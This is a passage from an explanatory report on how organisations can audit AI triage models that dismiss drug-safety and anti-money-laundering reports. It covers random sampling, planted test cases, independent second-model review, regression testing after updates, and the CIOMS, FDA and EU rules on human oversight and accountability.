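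Random checks in the low-risk group are the only protection against a bad risk score. If the triage model itself produces the score, it will be low for exactly those reports that the model misunderstood. For example, a hospital stay mentioned only in an unread attachment does not raise the score. It is better to base the score partly on other signs, such as unopened attachments, searches that returned nothing, or a patient's own account in place of a doctor's. U.S. Bank's staff made a similar check when they sampled transactions just below the alert thresholds.

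An audit should also include escalated reports that specialists closed. If specialists overlook 10% of the 475 serious cases they receive, they wrongly close about 48, nearly twice as many as the model misses. These cases are also easier to find, because specialists close only about 10,000 reports. A random sample of 300 of those reports has a 77% chance of containing at least one wrongly closed case.

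### Planting known cases

Auditors overlook serious cases too, which makes the estimate of missed escalations too low. A company can measure how often this happens by mixing reports it knows to be serious into the audit without telling the auditors which ones they are. If the auditors recognise 70% of these reports, the company can divide its estimate by 0.7 to correct for the cases they overlook.

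Planted cases may also make reviewers better at their work. Airports already use a system called Threat Image Projection, which shows security staff fictitious weapons in X-ray images of real bags and tells them when they have spotted one. Its main purposes are training and checking individual performance, but Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones.

In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. Adding trials with a known T, followed by feedback, helped the students find more Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed rare. Further experiments suggested that the added targets worked by making targets seem more common, and that they helped only with real targets that closely resembled the added ones.

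Planting only reports of obvious deaths would therefore probably not make a drug company's reviewers better at noticing a hospital stay mentioned in passing. Planting enough cases also takes time. In half of the students' sessions, 50 planted targets raised the share of trials with a T from 10% to 25%. For serious cases to make up 25% of an audit of 1,000 dismissals, a company would have to add about 330 of them.

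The evidence from other experiments is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one remedy worked in an earlier series of experiments, which was to give people bursts of trials with common targets and feedback, but this also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. Epping and colleagues tested an option that takes less work, and found that people missed fewer cancerous cells in images of blood cells when they gave a probability instead of a yes or no.

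Companies can also plant test cases in the live queue to check the whole system, including the software that reads attachments and assigns reports to queues. They have to mark these cases in a way that the model and reviewers cannot see, and remove them before anyone sends them to a regulator as real events.

### Using a second model

Another way to find misses is to run a second model on the dismissed reports. This works only if the two models make different mistakes. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93. For the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

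A second model may therefore catch a serious event that the first one misread, but neither is likely to notice that a report leaves out what happened in hospital. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in models checking AI-written clinical notes. Five kinds of remedy, including rewording the instructions and taking several votes, did not make the models good at detecting omissions. People may not do much better, since the paper cites a study in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients, although they found omissions about as often as other errors.

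The second model should not see the first model's answer. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) shows that a false claim from an earlier screening can change a model's verdict even when the model can inspect the evidence itself. Telling the model to ignore such claims can also stop it from using correct ones. CIOMS suggests running an independent model in parallel with the main one and says that a model's output should ideally be judged by a different model.

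Litvak did not measure false alarms, which determine how much extra work a second model creates. If the model flagged 15 of the 25 misses and 10% of the other dismissals in the example, specialists would have to read about 9,000 more reports, or 600 for each serious case found. That is worth doing if missing a serious case is worse than reading 600 more reports. A company with fewer staff could use the second model's score to choose which dismissals to audit.

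### Learning from later events

Later events reveal some missed escalations without an audit. A doctor may report the same hospital stay that a patient mentioned a month earlier, a manufacturer may recall a pump, or the police may seize an account after the bank closed alerts about it. The organisation should then check how the model handled the earlier report and whether that report contained enough information to justify escalation. If the patient's condition became serious only after the earlier report, the model did not make a mistake.

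A company can also estimate the miss rate without reading thousands of dismissals, by using pairs of reports about the same event. Suppose doctors report 40 serious reactions that patients had already reported in enough detail, and the model had dismissed three of the patients' reports. The estimated miss rate is then 7.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 20%. But events that two people report are probably more severe and easier to recognise than the rest, so the true rate may be higher.

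After a recall, the company should search all its dismissed reports about that product. This search can find a group of related misses that a random sample would almost certainly not reveal, though it won't show how often the model misses serious cases in general.

### Checking again after every change

A triage system can start missing cases it used to catch after a supplier updates the model, someone rewrites its instructions, or the incoming reports change. CIOMS recommends keeping a set of inputs with known correct outputs and running them after each change to the system. Human reviewers should also focus on whatever has changed. If a company adds a translation tool, for example, they should check more of the translated reports.

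The overall score on such a set is not enough to compare two versions of a model. Suppose the old and new versions each miss six of 300 serious cases. If they miss different cases, the new version dismisses six that the old one escalated. Those six might all describe silent pump failures, which would be a good reason not to install the new version. Because a language model's answers vary between runs, the company should run both versions several times before drawing conclusions.

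When a company updates its model, it can also look for old misses by running the new version on last year's dismissed reports and having specialists read the ones the new version would escalate. Those reports are worth reviewing even if the company decides not to adopt the new version.

CIOMS also mentions the Predetermined Change Control Plan, which the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators describe for software in medical devices. The developer specifies in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will test them, and what their benefits and risks are. CIOMS thinks the same principles could conceivably apply to drug safety. Such a plan would work for changes the company makes itself, but not if a supplier can change the model without notice, so the company should insist on a fixed version.

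If a model is found to have missed serious cases, CIOMS suggests that people review all the cases it classified as non-serious until the company has understood and dealt with the problem. In the example, they would have to review about 1,720 reports a week, which would take seven people working full-time. Few companies have seven specialists to spare, so they need to decide in advance who would do the review and which reports to read first.

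The missed report itself cannot wait for the investigation, because its legal deadline has probably already passed.

### What the rules require

The CIOMS report states what the regulators and drug companies on its working group could agree on, though CIOMS does not make law. It says that some human oversight is always necessary, and that more is needed where an undetected error could do more harm. It also says that a company using AI for a major task without a person in or on the loop should justify this with a risk assessment and have safeguards in place. CIOMS acknowledges that the field has little experience testing people and AI as a team, so nobody yet knows which arrangement works best in drug safety.

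In January 2025, FDA published draft guidance on AI that produces information for regulatory decisions about medicines. As CIOMS summarises it, FDA rates a model's risk by how much the model influences a decision and how harmful a wrong decision would be. It is unclear how far this guidance covers a company's own triage, but a model that closes safety reports by itself would rate high on both measures. The European Medicines Agency's 2024 reflection paper also singles out uses that affect patient safety or substantially affect regulatory decisions. In January 2026, the two agencies set common principles for AI in medicine development, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026). Companies that use AI still have to meet existing rules, including reporting deadlines.

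Article 76(5) of the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) requires "meaningful human intervention" in certain decisions that result from automated processes or AI. These include decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out an occasional transaction, and to increase or reduce the checks on a customer. The regulation applies from July 2027, and Huyut notes that customers will be able to obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it.

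The right to challenge a decision protects people the bank wrongly turns away, but it will not uncover misses, because a launderer the bank accepts will not complain. The list of decisions also does not mention closing an alert. If a bank's model dismisses a sanctions alert and the bank then opens the account, the article clearly covers the decision to open it. It is less clear whether the article covers a model that closes an alert about an existing customer's payments, since the bank may not have made any decision about keeping that customer.

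European data protection law offers a guide to what "meaningful" might mean. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) cites guidelines under which a decision still counts as solely automated if human involvement is only a token gesture. If a clerk approves hundreds of the model's dismissals an hour without opening the files, those decisions would probably still count as solely automated.

The US rule on suspicious activity reports does not specify whether alerts must be closed by a person. The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to have an independent audit function test their anti-money-laundering programmes, and a bank could use these audits to sample the alerts a model has closed. Under FinCEN's proposed rule, described earlier, a bank could not ignore results that showed a high risk.

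### Who answers for a miss

The organisation is responsible for a missed escalation, whether a person or a model made the mistake. CIOMS says that AI systems cannot be held accountable and that companies remain responsible for the quality of their safety systems, including the AI in them. A contractor may do the monitoring, but only under the company's supervision. A contract with a software supplier may let the company recover some money after a failure, but the duty to report stays with the company that holds the drug's approval, makes the device or runs the account.

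Individuals can also be liable, like the U.S. Bank official who kept the cap on alerts despite warnings. It would be much less reasonable to blame a reviewer who overlooked the one serious case in 3,583 dismissals, since the experiments suggest most people would sometimes do the same.

CIOMS recommends that a governance group with members from different departments name an accountable person for each stage of a system's life and have someone sign off the documentation before the system goes into use. For a triage model, that sign-off should cover the escalation threshold, how many dismissed reports people will audit, and how many misses would lead the company to switch the model off. If the company later misses a serious case, it will be clear who accepted that risk and on what evidence.
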